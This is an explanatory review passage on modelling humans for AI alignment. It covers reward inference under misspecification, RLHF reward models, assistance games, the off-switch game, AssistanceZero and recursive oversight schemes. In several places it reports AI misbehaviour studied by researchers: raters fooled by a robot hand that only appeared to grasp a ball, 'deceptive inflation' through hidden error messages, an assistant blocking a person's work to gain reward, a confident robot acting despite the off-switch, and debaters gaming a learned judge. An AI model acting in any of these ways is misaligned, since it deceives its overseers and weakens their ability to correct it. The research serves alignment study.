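The last two rows of the table show that prediction accuracy can be a poor guide to how well a model has learned values. The network with no starting assumption predicted the optimal planner's moves best, but the reward it inferred was useless with any other planner. The network and the reward had adapted to each other, so they produced the right moves together. The exact planner recovered almost all the reward while predicting only a quarter of the moves.

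A cooking partner only needs to predict what the cook will do. With any of the three explanations of the clockwise cook, the agent can predict where the cook will go next. It knows its goal from the rules of the game, so it can find a best response. Skalse and Abate draw a similar distinction. An inferred reward has to match the person's real intentions if developers want to know what the person is after, but not if they only want to help a system imitate the person.

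The cook's past behaviour fits all three explanations equally well, but which one is true matters once the agent can change the kitchen. Suppose the agent has to block one direction around the ring. If the cook likes walking clockwise, the agent should leave that direction open. If the cook cares about nothing, either choice is fine. If walking clockwise is a mistake that the cook would rather avoid, the agent should block that direction.

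Goals can still help predict what people do when recordings are scarce or the situation is new, as in the Boltzmann policy distribution. But a human model that assumes the wrong goals may predict behaviour well enough for coordination, and the error may not show for a long time.

### How accurate does the human model have to be?

No human model is perfect, so reward inference would be a poor basis for AI systems that serve people if every small error in the model could ruin the result. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show that a small error can ruin the result, but argue that this is unlikely in practice.

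In a simplified version of their example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1. They prefer low numbers if a parameter θ is near 0 and high numbers if it is near 1. An observer using the Boltzmann model sees them choose 0.9 and infers that θ is high. But suppose that when θ is almost exactly 0, the person is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a number within some minuscule distance of 0.9. This range is so narrow that the person's overall behaviour hardly changes, yet the choice of 0.9 becomes strong evidence that θ is almost 0.

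Hong and colleagues prove that such a person can exist for any finite set of recorded choices and any task with continuous actions, however closely the human model matches them. The habit has to fall exactly on the recorded choices, though, which is very contrived. Under a condition that excludes such cases, they prove

E[ ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ] ≤ (2/c) · E[ KL(π* ‖ π̃) ]

θ* and θ̃ are the true and inferred reward parameters, π* is the person's real policy, and π̃ is the human model. The average on the right is over the states the person visits. The constant c measures how sharply the log-probability of a choice curves as the reward parameters change. If the average divergence is 0.05, the squared error is at most 0.05 when c = 2 and at most 1 when c = 0.1. The guarantee is weaker when c is small because the person's choices then carry little information about the reward.

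The condition roughly requires that once an action becomes less attractive as a reward grows, it never becomes more attractive again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Although the condition sounds natural, Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates it.

They then tested simulated people who were short-sighted or underestimated the chance of slipping, and found that small errors in the model of the human led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game where players steer a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown reward was the position of the pad. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed they played well could misjudge where they were trying to land.

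The researchers cloned a policy from these games and treated it as the true human policy. They tried human models ranging from near-optimal play to the clone itself, and the error in the inferred pad position fell as the model approached the clone. This is encouraging, but each improvement moved the model directly towards a known answer, and only one number in the reward was unknown. In general, a better model of human behaviour might not reduce the error so steadily.

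*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out exactly which errors are harmless when the observer has unlimited data. No error is harmless if the observer assumes optimal behaviour. If the observer assumes Boltzmann rationality, the inferred reward ranks all policies correctly only when the observer is wrong about nothing except the value of β, which must be positive. The inferred reward still identifies the best policies as long as the person chooses the best actions more often than any others, which allows for many kinds of bias.

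None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong belief about how actions affect the world. Suppose someone can have a snack worth 1 now or a meal worth 1.5 one step later. They discount the next step by half, so the meal is worth 0.75 to them now, and they tend to take the snack. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 would infer from the same choices that the meal is worth 0.83. If an assistant relying on that estimate could serve either one immediately, it would bring the snack, although the person would rather have the meal.

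This analysis counts any change in the best policies, however small, as a failure. Skalse and Abate (2024) replaced that test with a distance that is zero only when two rewards rank all policies the same way, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They still conclude that very mild errors in the human model can lead to very large errors in the learned reward.

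Skalse and Abate also criticise how Hong and colleagues measure error. Doubling every reward changes no decision, but can put the result far from the original by ordinary distance. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for the same action are very close but lead to opposite behaviour. Skalse and Abate add that Hong and colleagues don't establish how often their condition on the human policy holds.

The disagreement is partly about which standard to apply. Skalse and Abate want a guarantee that covers every possible reward, while Hong and colleagues look at what tends to happen with natural biases. Developers can reasonably expect a better human model to give a better estimate of one or two unknown quantities in a simple task. They have much less reason to expect this when estimating everything a person values.

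### The human model behind language models

Developers of language models use reward inference on a large scale. They show people two replies to the same request and ask which is better. They then train a reward model, a network that gives each reply a score r, to predict the answers:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

This is the Boltzmann model with two options and β = 1. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. The developers then train the language model to write replies that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. A reward model is therefore also a model of how people choose, and what the language model learns depends on whether people choose this way.

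The prediction depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to the score of every reply to one request doesn't change the prediction, so comparing replies to the same request can't show whether a good reply to one request is worth more than a good reply to another.

The formula also can't distinguish disagreement between raters from indifference. Suppose 60% of raters always prefer a short reply and 40% always prefer a long one. The best-fitting score for the short reply is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, just as it would be if every rater were nearly indifferent and chose the short reply 60% of the time. A language model trained on these scores will lean towards short replies for everybody. This hardly matters if raters are nearly indifferent, but it gives 40% of people the wrong kind of reply if they disagree.

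A single score per reply also forces preferences into a consistent order. If raters choose A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, the formula implies that they choose A over C with odds of 16 to 1, or about 94% of the time. But the preferences of real groups can form a cycle. If a third of raters rank the replies A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The reward model fits these preferences best by giving all three replies the same score, which predicts an even split for every pair.

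Errors that raters share are harder to notice, because the reward model can fit them perfectly. If 70% of raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, the wrong answer scores about 0.85 higher. Collecting more ratings makes that figure more precise but doesn't correct the error. The problem gets worse when raters see only part of what the AI system did.

Developers could include questions with known answers, measure how often raters get them wrong, and correct the scores for other questions. This is the same idea as learning a person's biases from tasks with known rewards, and it has the same weakness. The correction works only if raters make similar mistakes on the questions nobody can check.

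## How can an assistant help when it does not know the goal?

An assistant that does not know a person's goal can ask before it does anything with serious consequences, and the person can explain, demonstrate and object. Reward inference leaves out this interaction because it treats the person only as something to observe. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) puts these exchanges into one model, which researchers now call an assistance game.

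"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" addresses two faults in the simpler plan of inferring a person's reward and giving it to a robot. The first is that a robot that learns its owner likes coffee in the morning might try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by making the owner's reward the robot's objective from the start. The second fault, which is harder to fix, is that reward inference usually assumes people do a task efficiently, but making a cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else to make it. A good teacher would also show where the spare coffee is, although this takes longer.

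### A shared reward that only one player knows

An assistance game is a common-payoff game in which only the person knows what the shared reward is. It begins with a random draw of a goal θ from a distribution that both players know, but only the person sees θ. Both try to maximise the expected return, as in Overcooked, but the reward R(s, a, b; θ) depends on θ as well as on the state s, the assistant's action a and the person's action b.

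If the person follows a fixed policy for each goal, the assistant faces a single-agent problem, as in behaviour-cloning play, except that the goal is hidden. This is a partially observable Markov decision process. The assistant keeps a belief about the goal θ, P(θ | history), and updates it by Bayes' rule, as in reward inference. It then picks the action with the highest expected return, including the value of what the action will reveal about θ. This gives it a reason to watch before it acts, even without a separate reward for learning.

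*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what the assistant learns from an action depends on the person's entire policy. When someone building a shape puts the next block on top, the assistant learns about the intended shape only if the person would probably have put the block elsewhere for a different shape. So the assistant still needs a model that links goals to actions, and an unexpected action could still mean either a different goal or a mistake.

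### Why it pays to teach and to defer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show why people gain by teaching a robot. In their example, a person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and at first the robot considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

Suppose θ is 0.49. If the person considers only the value of their own items, they make two staples. The robot infers that θ is below one half and makes 90 more staples, for a total of 92 × 0.51, or about 46.9 points. If the person instead makes one of each item, they lose 0.02 points on their own items, but the robot infers that they value both kinds equally and makes 50 of each, which brings the total to 51. Making one of each gives the higher total whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

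A person who understands the robot will therefore not act as ordinary reward inference assumes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect this from experienced users. In their navigation simulations, robots did better after demonstrations chosen to teach than after ones chosen to earn the most reward. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents an exponentially faster way to solve these games that doesn't require the human to be rational. In the method's solutions to larger problems, the human also teaches, and the robot interprets the human's actions as teaching.

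Uncertainty about the goal also gives the assistant a reason to accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) reduces this to one decision. A robot can act, switch itself off, or let the person decide whether it goes ahead. Suppose it believes that the action has a 60% chance of gaining the person 10 points and a 40% chance of costing them 12. Acting is worth 1.2 on average and switching off is worth nothing. If the person decides wrongly with probability e, deferring to them is worth

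0.6 · 10 · (1 − e) − 0.4 · 12 · e = 6 − 10.8e

which is better than acting as long as e is below about 44%. But a robot that is certain the action will gain 10 points has nothing to learn from the person, and deferring only adds the risk that they wrongly stop it. The argument therefore needs a fairly reliable person as well as an uncertain robot. The probabilities are also the robot's own beliefs, as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes explicit, so a robot that is confident and wrong will go ahead.

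### Shah's case for studying coordination

The best pair of policies in an assistance game is the one the two players would choose if they could agree on everything before the person learned the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program the person to follow such an agreement and leave the coordination problem for later work.

*The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a game where a person is still learning which of several options is best and uses their choices as a code to inform a robot. The person and robot can learn as fast as possible if they use the same code, but the result can be arbitrarily bad if the robot decodes the choices differently.

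In his 2019 post about the Overcooked study, Shah argued that assistance games are too hard to solve all at once. Deep reinforcement learning struggles to learn preferences and coordinate at the same time, so scaling up the full game leads to an environment that isn't strategically complex. He suggested working on the two parts separately. Most researchers had worked on learning preferences, usually with a single agent. The Overcooked study isolates coordination by giving the agent the true reward.

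Shah expected that any approach to alignment based on assistance games would need research on human-AI coordination. His main doubt was whether assistance games are the right approach. He thought they were reasonably likely to be useful if developers keep building AI systems through machine learning, but he did not expect them to solve everything. For instance, they may not stop a trained system from pursuing a different goal from the one its developers trained it on. He also told readers to treat these arguments as after-the-fact rationalisations. He guessed that the study would help safety most by getting more researchers to work on human-AI interaction, so that they discover problems sooner.

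### Building a house without the blueprint

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, tackled both parts together in a Minecraft building task. The task has more than 10^400 possible goals, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20. The world is a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types (including air). Only the person sees the blueprint of the house. At each step, the person and the assistant can each move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. They share a score, which rises by one for each block correctly placed or broken and falls by one for each mistake.

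The blueprints come from a collection of houses that people designed freely, and the researchers tested the assistants on houses not used in training. Most of the 10^400 arrangements look nothing like a house, so an assistant that knows what houses look like can rule out most of them. Some jobs, such as digging out the foundation, require little knowledge of the blueprint, while adding decorations requires a lot.

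The researchers first trained an assistant with PPO, the algorithm from the 2019 Overcooked study, using a behaviour-cloned human model as its partner. PPO easily built a house when it knew the blueprint. Without the blueprint, it learned to build almost nothing. Most of its early blocks were wrong, so the clearest pattern in the rewards was that building loses points. Even good guesses produce a noisy signal, since a block with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average but loses a point 40% of the time. The reward also depends on the human model's moves, which the assistant can influence only indirectly.

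Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly. But Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might get more reward by stopping the person from building so that it can do the work itself.

Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from choosing actions. It adapts AlphaZero, whose search needs to know the next state and the reward. Here the next state depends on what the person does, and the reward depends on the hidden blueprint. AssistanceZero therefore uses a neural network with memory that produces four outputs:

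- which actions look promising for the assistant;
- how much reward to expect from here on;
- the probability of each block type at each position in the blueprint;
- the probability of each action the person might take next.

To look ahead, the search picks a promising action for the assistant, draws a human action from the predictions and works out the resulting state. It estimates the reward by averaging over possible blueprints:

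estimated reward = Σ_θ P(θ | history) · R(s, a, b; θ)

Suppose the network gives a 75% chance that an empty position should hold stone. Placing stone there would earn an average of 0.75 − 0.25, or 0.5 points. At 40%, it would lose an average of 0.2 points, so the assistant does better to wait until the person's moves make the blueprint clearer. The search continues until it reaches a new situation, then uses the network's estimate of future reward instead of simulating the rest of the game.

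After each batch of games, the network learns to imitate the actions the search chose and to predict the rewards that followed. It also learns to predict the blueprint and the human model's moves, both of which the simulator stores. The table gives averages over 1,000 games with the cloned human model. A human action is placing or breaking a block.

| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Share built by assistant |
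|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

With AssistanceZero, the pair completed more of the house and the human model did 21% less building. The assistant did just as well with search turned off after training, so its advantage didn't come from extra computing during the game. Without the network's memory, the assistant contributed nothing.

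### Eight models of a builder

Laidlaw and colleagues then compared eight human models to see which produced the best assistant. They recorded five people in 18 games, nine played alone and nine with an experienced player who helped without seeing the blueprint. They used behaviour cloning to train one model on the solo games, one on the assisted games and one on both. They built three more by adding piKL, the human-regularised search described earlier, to each of these models. The last two models used no human data. One, trained with PPO, was roughly Boltzmann-rational, and the other, trained with AlphaZero, was close to optimal.

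The table compares four of these models with people building alone. Prediction error is the cross-entropy on people's recorded actions, and lower is better.

| Human model | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Clone of all games | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| piKL with that clone | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
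| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The two models without human data built much faster than people but predicted them badly. The PPO model's predictions were worse than giving equal probability to each of the game's 20,000 or so actions, which would score about 10. The clone predicted people best, but when it built alone, its small errors accumulated and it built much more slowly than people. piKL predicted people almost as well as the clone and built at about human speed, partly because the researchers chose the strength of its search with this in mind.

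They trained an assistant with each model and tested each assistant with all eight models, playing 100 games per pair. The assistants trained with piKL models did best overall, both in how much of the house the pair completed and in how much work they saved the human model. Those trained with the PPO and AlphaZero models did worst. Three of the eight test partners were piKL models, which may have favoured assistants trained with that kind of partner. But the result fits the Overcooked finding that agents trained with a partner that plays too well do worse with people.

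It also suggests that piKL doesn't always need as much data as it had in Hanabi. Minecraft building has fewer hidden conventions, and a search with access to the blueprint can correct many of a weak clone's mistakes.

### Sixteen builders and three assistants

Developers usually pretrain language-model assistants on human text and then fine-tune them on examples of good replies. Laidlaw and colleagues adapted both stages to Minecraft. They first trained a network, which could not see the blueprint, to predict the cloned human model's moves in 10,000 games. The resulting assistant builds only when it is confident about what the person will do next, much like software that autocompletes code. They then fine-tuned it to imitate the experienced human helper.

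In games with the piKL human model, neither the pretrained assistant nor the fine-tuned one helped much. The human model needed 245 actions alone, 240 with the pretrained assistant and 241 with the fine-tuned one. With an AssistanceZero assistant trained on the same piKL model, it needed 179.

Sixteen people then built houses in Minecraft. Each built the same house five times, first for practice and then in four conditions: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. The order of the conditions varied to balance out the effect of practice, and participants weren't told anything about their helpers.

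Participants rated the expert's helpfulness at 4.0 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the fine-tuned assistant's at 1.7, with 90% confidence intervals of ±0.3 to ±0.5. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone (p < .05, one-sided). Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. In one case it had built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the others. Nobody had programmed this response, which follows from treating the person's action as evidence about the blueprint.

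The difference in ratings is large enough to be convincing even with 16 people. The evidence that AssistanceZero saves work is weaker, because the test was one-sided. The comparison with standard training is also limited. The fine-tuned assistant had only nine games by one expert to imitate, and the researchers left out reinforcement learning from human ratings, because it is hard to judge a single move such as a step to the left.

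### What the Minecraft task leaves out

Fixing the human model turns the game into a problem the assistant can solve, but removes the person's reason to teach. A real person may learn what the assistant responds to and start sending clearer signals, which the recordings can't show. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) analyses a repeated game in which both sides learn. Its algorithms approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward the best pair of policies would earn. The total shortfall from that level after T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4), so making the average shortfall per round ten times smaller takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. The paper also proves that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable. These are worst-case results, and real people may be much easier to learn with.

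The assistant also trains on a known list of goals. As with the hidden types of partner, it can't use Bayes' rule to infer a goal that isn't on the list. In his thesis, Hadfield-Menell shows that a robot whose model omits something the person cares about can keep making mistakes indefinitely. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) describes one response, in which a language model proposes new goals during a conversation, drops those that no longer fit and ranks the rest. This removes the fixed list, but the assistant can still only consider goals the language model proposes.

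*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes an assistant that does not try to infer the goal. It completes only text that a language model can predict with high confidence, such as routine code, and leaves the design decisions to the person. The pretrained Minecraft assistant worked similarly and barely helped, but writing programs may involve more predictable work than building houses.

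Finally, Minecraft has a clear score because the simulator can count wrong blocks during training, but nobody can count errors in a personal statement that way.

### From blocks to conversations

Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language models in assistance games where the actions are messages. Each goal would be a written description of a task. One language model, perhaps fine-tuned on real chats, would be given the description and play the user, while the assistant would see only the conversation. Another model, also given the description, would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. For programming, a set of tests could define the goal.

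As in CollabLLM, scoring the whole conversation gives the assistant a reason to ask questions. The assistant also gains less by fooling the simulated user, because the judge would still give it a low score. If some tests are hidden from the user, the assistant should look for bugs the user wouldn't notice. This assumes that the judge is hard to fool and that a written description captures what the user wants.

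Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested something very close to this proposal in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained a small language model as an assistant, using reinforcement learning in conversations with simulated users. The simulated users and the judges knew the user's intent, but the assistant didn't. One simulated user was a language model prompted to act as a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on real users' messages, following Naous and colleagues.

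Training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score in simulation from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. The researchers then had 283 people work on writing tasks and choose between replies from two assistants at each turn. People preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing user to the original only 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user to the original 58.1% of the time (95% interval 54.3 to 61.8), and to the one trained with the role-playing user 57.3% of the time. On a separate benchmark, a larger fine-tuned user improved the assistant further, but a larger role-playing user made no significant difference.

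Wu and colleagues found that training with a role-playing user benefited real writers, so such users can be useful. But here both assistants had the same goals, judges and training method, so the difference comes from the human model. The gain is modest, and people chose the reply they liked better, which doesn't show whether the assistant achieved what they wanted. The intents were brief summaries, partly because Naous and colleagues had found that simulated users were less useful when given every detail. A brief summary gives a judge much less to check than a blueprint does.

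*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same framework without training the assistant. Its method, REVOIR, uses a language model to propose several possible intents and weigh them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and asks a question only if the expected improvement is worth the user's time.

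Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that a user wants a short summary and a 40% chance that they want a long one. The right version is worth 1 and the wrong one is worth 0. If the assistant has only one attempt, guessing that the user wants the short one has an expected value of 0.6. Asking first is worth 0.9 if having to answer a question subtracts 0.1. But if the user can correct a wrong guess, and this also subtracts 0.1, guessing first is worth 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.9, or 0.96, so the assistant should write the short summary and wait for a reply.

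Nguyen-Hien and colleagues report that REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of users' unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk, in simulated cooking tasks when it had example users to learn from. An assistant fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. In a separate question-answering test, REVOIR asked fewer questions when users could correct its answers. Ordinary reasoning models tended to ask for less clarification when given more time to think.

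All of these users were simulated by language models. Suh and colleagues found no gain with real people from using this kind of human model. Human annotators agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 decisions about whether to accept an answer, which is somewhat reassuring. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call testing with real users an important next step.

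## What do models of people do in recursive oversight?

Few people can tell whether a chatbot has designed a good transit system for a city, even if they can tell whether it has written a good birthday poem. The plan may run to hundreds of pages, and its effects may take ten years to show. If developers reward plans that look good to a hurried reader, they may get plans that look good but aren't. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls such tasks "beyond human scale" because one person can't do them or take in enough to judge an attempt.

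Recursive oversight is a family of proposals for supervising this kind of work. People judge the work with help from AI systems, which people have already supervised in the same way on easier work. Training takes far more judgements than people can supply, so a model of people usually supplies most of them.

Agents in behaviour-cloning play also train with a learned stand-in for a person. This similarity is the only link between recursive oversight schemes and coordination research, and Shah's 2019 case for studying coordination doesn't extend to these schemes.

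### Iterated amplification

Christiano and colleagues want to train an AI system, X, to answer questions that a human expert, H, can't answer alone. They assume that H can split a hard question into easier ones and combine the answers. If the question is about a transit system, H might ask copies of X about the costs, the risks and which groups of passengers would benefit, then decide how much each answer matters. The team of H and several copies of X is called Amplify^H(X), and X learns to give the same answers as the team.

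H can't take part in every training example, so the researchers also train a predictor of H, written H′. Four processes run at the same time:

1. H answers a sample of questions with X's help. For each question, H asks X a subquestion, reads the answer, repeats this a fixed number of times and then gives a final answer. The system records all of H's decisions.
2. H′ learns to predict those decisions, meaning both the subquestions and the final answers.
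3. H′ takes H's place and works with X to answer many more questions.
4. X learns to give the resulting answers directly, without splitting the question.

At first X answers at random, so its help is useless and H can answer only the easiest questions. Once X has learned to answer those, H can use its help to answer slightly harder ones, and so on. If all goes well, X ends up approximating a huge team of copies of H.

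H′ is a behaviour-cloned model that only has to split questions and combine answers, which should take much less data than learning the whole task. But it is subject to distribution shift, because H's decisions depend on X's answers, and these change as X improves. Christiano and colleagues therefore keep recording H's decisions with the current X and updating H′, much as Carroll and colleagues suggested for cloned models of human cooks.

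*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls the simplest form of the scheme imitative amplification, and notes that the human's part doesn't always need an actual human. The proposal it describes adds a safeguard by having the human and model together inspect the model from time to time during training.

### An algorithm in place of the person

In their experiments, Christiano and colleagues used a hand-written algorithm as H, with no human participants, and trained X to solve five kinds of puzzle.

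One puzzle is to find where an item ends up after a fixed shuffle of 64 items is repeated up to 63 times. To find where item 7 goes after ten shuffles, the algorithm queries X for its position after five. If X returns position 31, the algorithm queries X for where an item at position 31 goes after five more. The algorithm can look up the effect of a single shuffle, so it can work out two or three shuffles without X. Once X has learned those, the algorithm can use X to work out four to seven shuffles, then eight to 15, and eventually up to 63.

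The other puzzles include finding the shortest path through a network and working out a variable's value from a long chain of definitions. X learned all five puzzles, at worst somewhat more slowly than a system trained on the correct answers, and its training used about twice as much computation per question. But it needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the algorithm per puzzle, while training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples.

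So X can learn a task when the only guidance is a way of splitting questions and a few facts that the splitter can look up. The experiments are very weak evidence about modeling people, because an algorithm that follows a few fixed rules is far easier to predict than a person weighing the risks of a transit plan. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show whether people can split real tasks usefully, or whether a model could learn how they do it. They expected that realistic tasks would take far more data and might require a good language model as H′. Language models are much better now, but simulated users still differ noticeably from real ones.

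### How errors add up

Suppose an answer depends on 100 steps, and H′ and X together get each step right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent and any one of them spoils the result, the chance of a correct answer is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

In the shuffling puzzle, an answer about 63 shuffles depends on a five-layer tree of 31 answers, including itself. With the same 1% error rate, it would be right about 73% of the time. Christiano and colleagues found that the team was slightly less accurate at each level of difficulty than X was at the level below, because the team needs several correct answers from X. But X learns from many examples, so it may pick up the general pattern and ignore some of the random mistakes.

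The calculation changes a great deal if the system can catch errors. In the shortest-path puzzle, after X suggests a first stop, the algorithm gets a second candidate, checks that both are next to the starting point, and if they are, asks which is closer. When X's answers are inconsistent, the algorithm can return a question mark instead of a guess.

A simpler kind of error correction is to do every step three times and take the majority answer. If the errors are independent, a step then fails only when at least two attempts are wrong, which happens about 0.03% of the time. The chance of getting through 100 steps rises from 37% to 97%.

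But three copies of the same human model won't make independent errors. If H′ gets a certain kind of question wrong, it will probably do so every time. Suppose half of the 1% error rate comes from mistakes that all three copies share. Voting removes nearly all the other errors, but the chance of a correct final answer is only about 60%. A different kind of checker, such as a real person, may therefore help more than extra copies of H′.

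### Learned judges

In iterated amplification, the human model copies how a person works through a question. In other schemes, it predicts only the person's verdict. Lang and Forré (2025) summarise one such scheme, recursive reward modelling, in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. Developers train AI systems with a reward model, the learned predictor of people's ratings described earlier, and then use those systems to help people evaluate the next generation. The new reward model predicts what a person with AI help would decide and supplies the reward in that person's place.

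An error can pass from one generation of assistants to the next. If the assistants never mention a certain kind of flaw, people overlook it and the reward model learns to ignore it. The next assistants then get no reward for pointing it out.

Debate also uses a judge. In an example from *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), two AI agents argue about where someone should go on holiday, with one proposing Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The person reads the exchange and picks a winner. They might not have thought of the passport, but they can follow the argument once an agent raises it.

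The debaters play a two-player zero-sum game, so developers can train them by self-play, as they do for Go. Self-play takes a very large number of games, and human judges are slow and expensive, so a model trained on people's verdicts would probably have to decide most debates.

Self-play suits the contest between the debaters, but it doesn't protect against a bad judge. A debater wins by convincing the judge, so if the judge is a learned model, a debater can win with arguments that wouldn't persuade a person. Hu and colleagues suspected something similar of their baseline agent in Hanabi. Developers could check for such arguments by having people judge a sample of the debates and comparing their verdicts with the model's.

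*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that debate may amplify a judge's strengths and weaknesses. A judge who is willing to correct a bias once somebody points it out could reach conclusions well beyond their own ability, while one who welcomes arguments that flatter the bias could end up more biased. Debate might then work only with judges above some threshold of ability, although the paper offers this as an intuition. If it is right, a model trained to imitate human judges could fall below the threshold even when those judges are above it.

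### Carrying human judgement to unfamiliar data

Imitative generalisation addresses a different problem. Suppose a developer has a set of labelled photos of two bird species, and one species always appears in snow. A neural network trained on the labels may learn to recognise snow, and it would then fail on photos taken in summer. A person would probably guess that the snow is irrelevant, but may not know how to tell the birds apart.

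The proposal is to search for written notes that would let people label the photos correctly. In symbols, the developer looks for the notes z that maximise

log P(z) + Σ_i log P_H(y_i | x_i, z)

Here P(z) is how plausible people find the notes before seeing the labels, and P_H is the probability that someone who has read them gives photo x_i its correct label y_i. Notes about the shape of the tail and notes about snow might fit the labelled photos equally well, but people would find the notes about the tail more plausible. A model then predicts which labels people who have read the chosen notes would give to the summer photos.

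The search may try thousands of sets of notes, so a human model has to replace people there too. The predictor is also subject to distribution shift, since it has to predict how people would judge unfamiliar photos with notes they may never have read. Developers can at least compare some of its predictions with real people's answers, even when nobody knows the correct labels.

### What did the overseer think had happened?

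So far, the human models only predict what people would do or decide, so they reproduce an overseer's mistakes. Lang and Forré propose a model that would help correct some of these by representing what the overseer believes the AI system did.

They cite an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People rated videos of its attempts. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but seemed to be holding it from the camera's angle, so the raters approved. If developers knew what the raters believed, they could count the approval as support for grasping the ball rather than hovering in front of it.

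In Lang and Forré's model, people care about certain features of what an AI system does, and each feature i has a value r_i. The rating someone gives and the true value of the behaviour are

rating = Σ_i (believed amount of feature i) · r_i

true value = Σ_i (actual amount of feature i) · r_i

Suppose someone values working code at 4 points and a security flaw at −5. They review two programs that both work and both contain a flaw. They rate the first −1 because they notice its flaw, and the second 4 because they miss its flaw. A learner that assumes they saw everything, and uses only these two features, treats the programs as identical despite their different ratings. Its best fit is the average, 1.5, so it scores working code with a flaw as mildly good.

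A learner that accounts for the reviewer missing the second flaw can treat the 4 as the rating for working code without a flaw. It then infers from the first program that a flaw lowers a program's value by 5, and reduces the second program's value to −1.

This works only because the reviewer noticed one of the flaws. If they had missed both, the ratings would fit any value for a security flaw, including a positive one. Lang and Forré prove more generally that such ambiguity cannot arise if the actual features of everything the AI system could do are weighted sums of the features people believe they saw in the examples they rated. People can misjudge many of the examples, as long as they sometimes notice each kind of problem.

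The theory extends 2024 work by Lang and colleagues on raters who see only part of what an AI system does. If the reward model receives the full record while the raters see only part of it, training can produce two problems. In "deceptive inflation", the system makes its work look better than it is, for instance by hiding error messages. In "overjustification", it wastes effort showing the raters that it did well.

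When the raters' only problem is missing information, developers can train the reward model on just what the raters saw, so that it learns to connect their ratings with the right evidence. Developers can then apply the model to full records, although Lang and Forré claim only that this could work in theory.

The harder case is a rater who sees everything but doesn't understand it. Here they suggest using two versions of a capable AI model, one to represent what actually happened and one to represent what a typical person would think happened. The second might be the same model instructed to think like a human evaluator, or an earlier, less capable version. Developers would learn the values r_i by fitting people's ratings to the second model's internal features, then apply those values to the first model's features.

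Lang and Forré haven't tested this, and they call the part about imitating human beliefs the most speculative. A model can answer as a person would while still representing the truth internally. If it does, the second version wouldn't reproduce the rater's blind spots.

The method also depends on telling a reviewer's mistakes from their preferences. If the reviewer saw the flaw in the second program and didn't mind it, "correcting" their judgment would replace their real opinion with an invented one. Armstrong and Mindermann described this ambiguity, and the belief model has to include the assumption that resolves it.

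Christiano and colleagues hoped to avoid this problem. In iterated amplification, H′ only has to predict decisions that H actually makes. But this means X also learns H's mistakes in splitting and combining.

### Deciding which rater to trust

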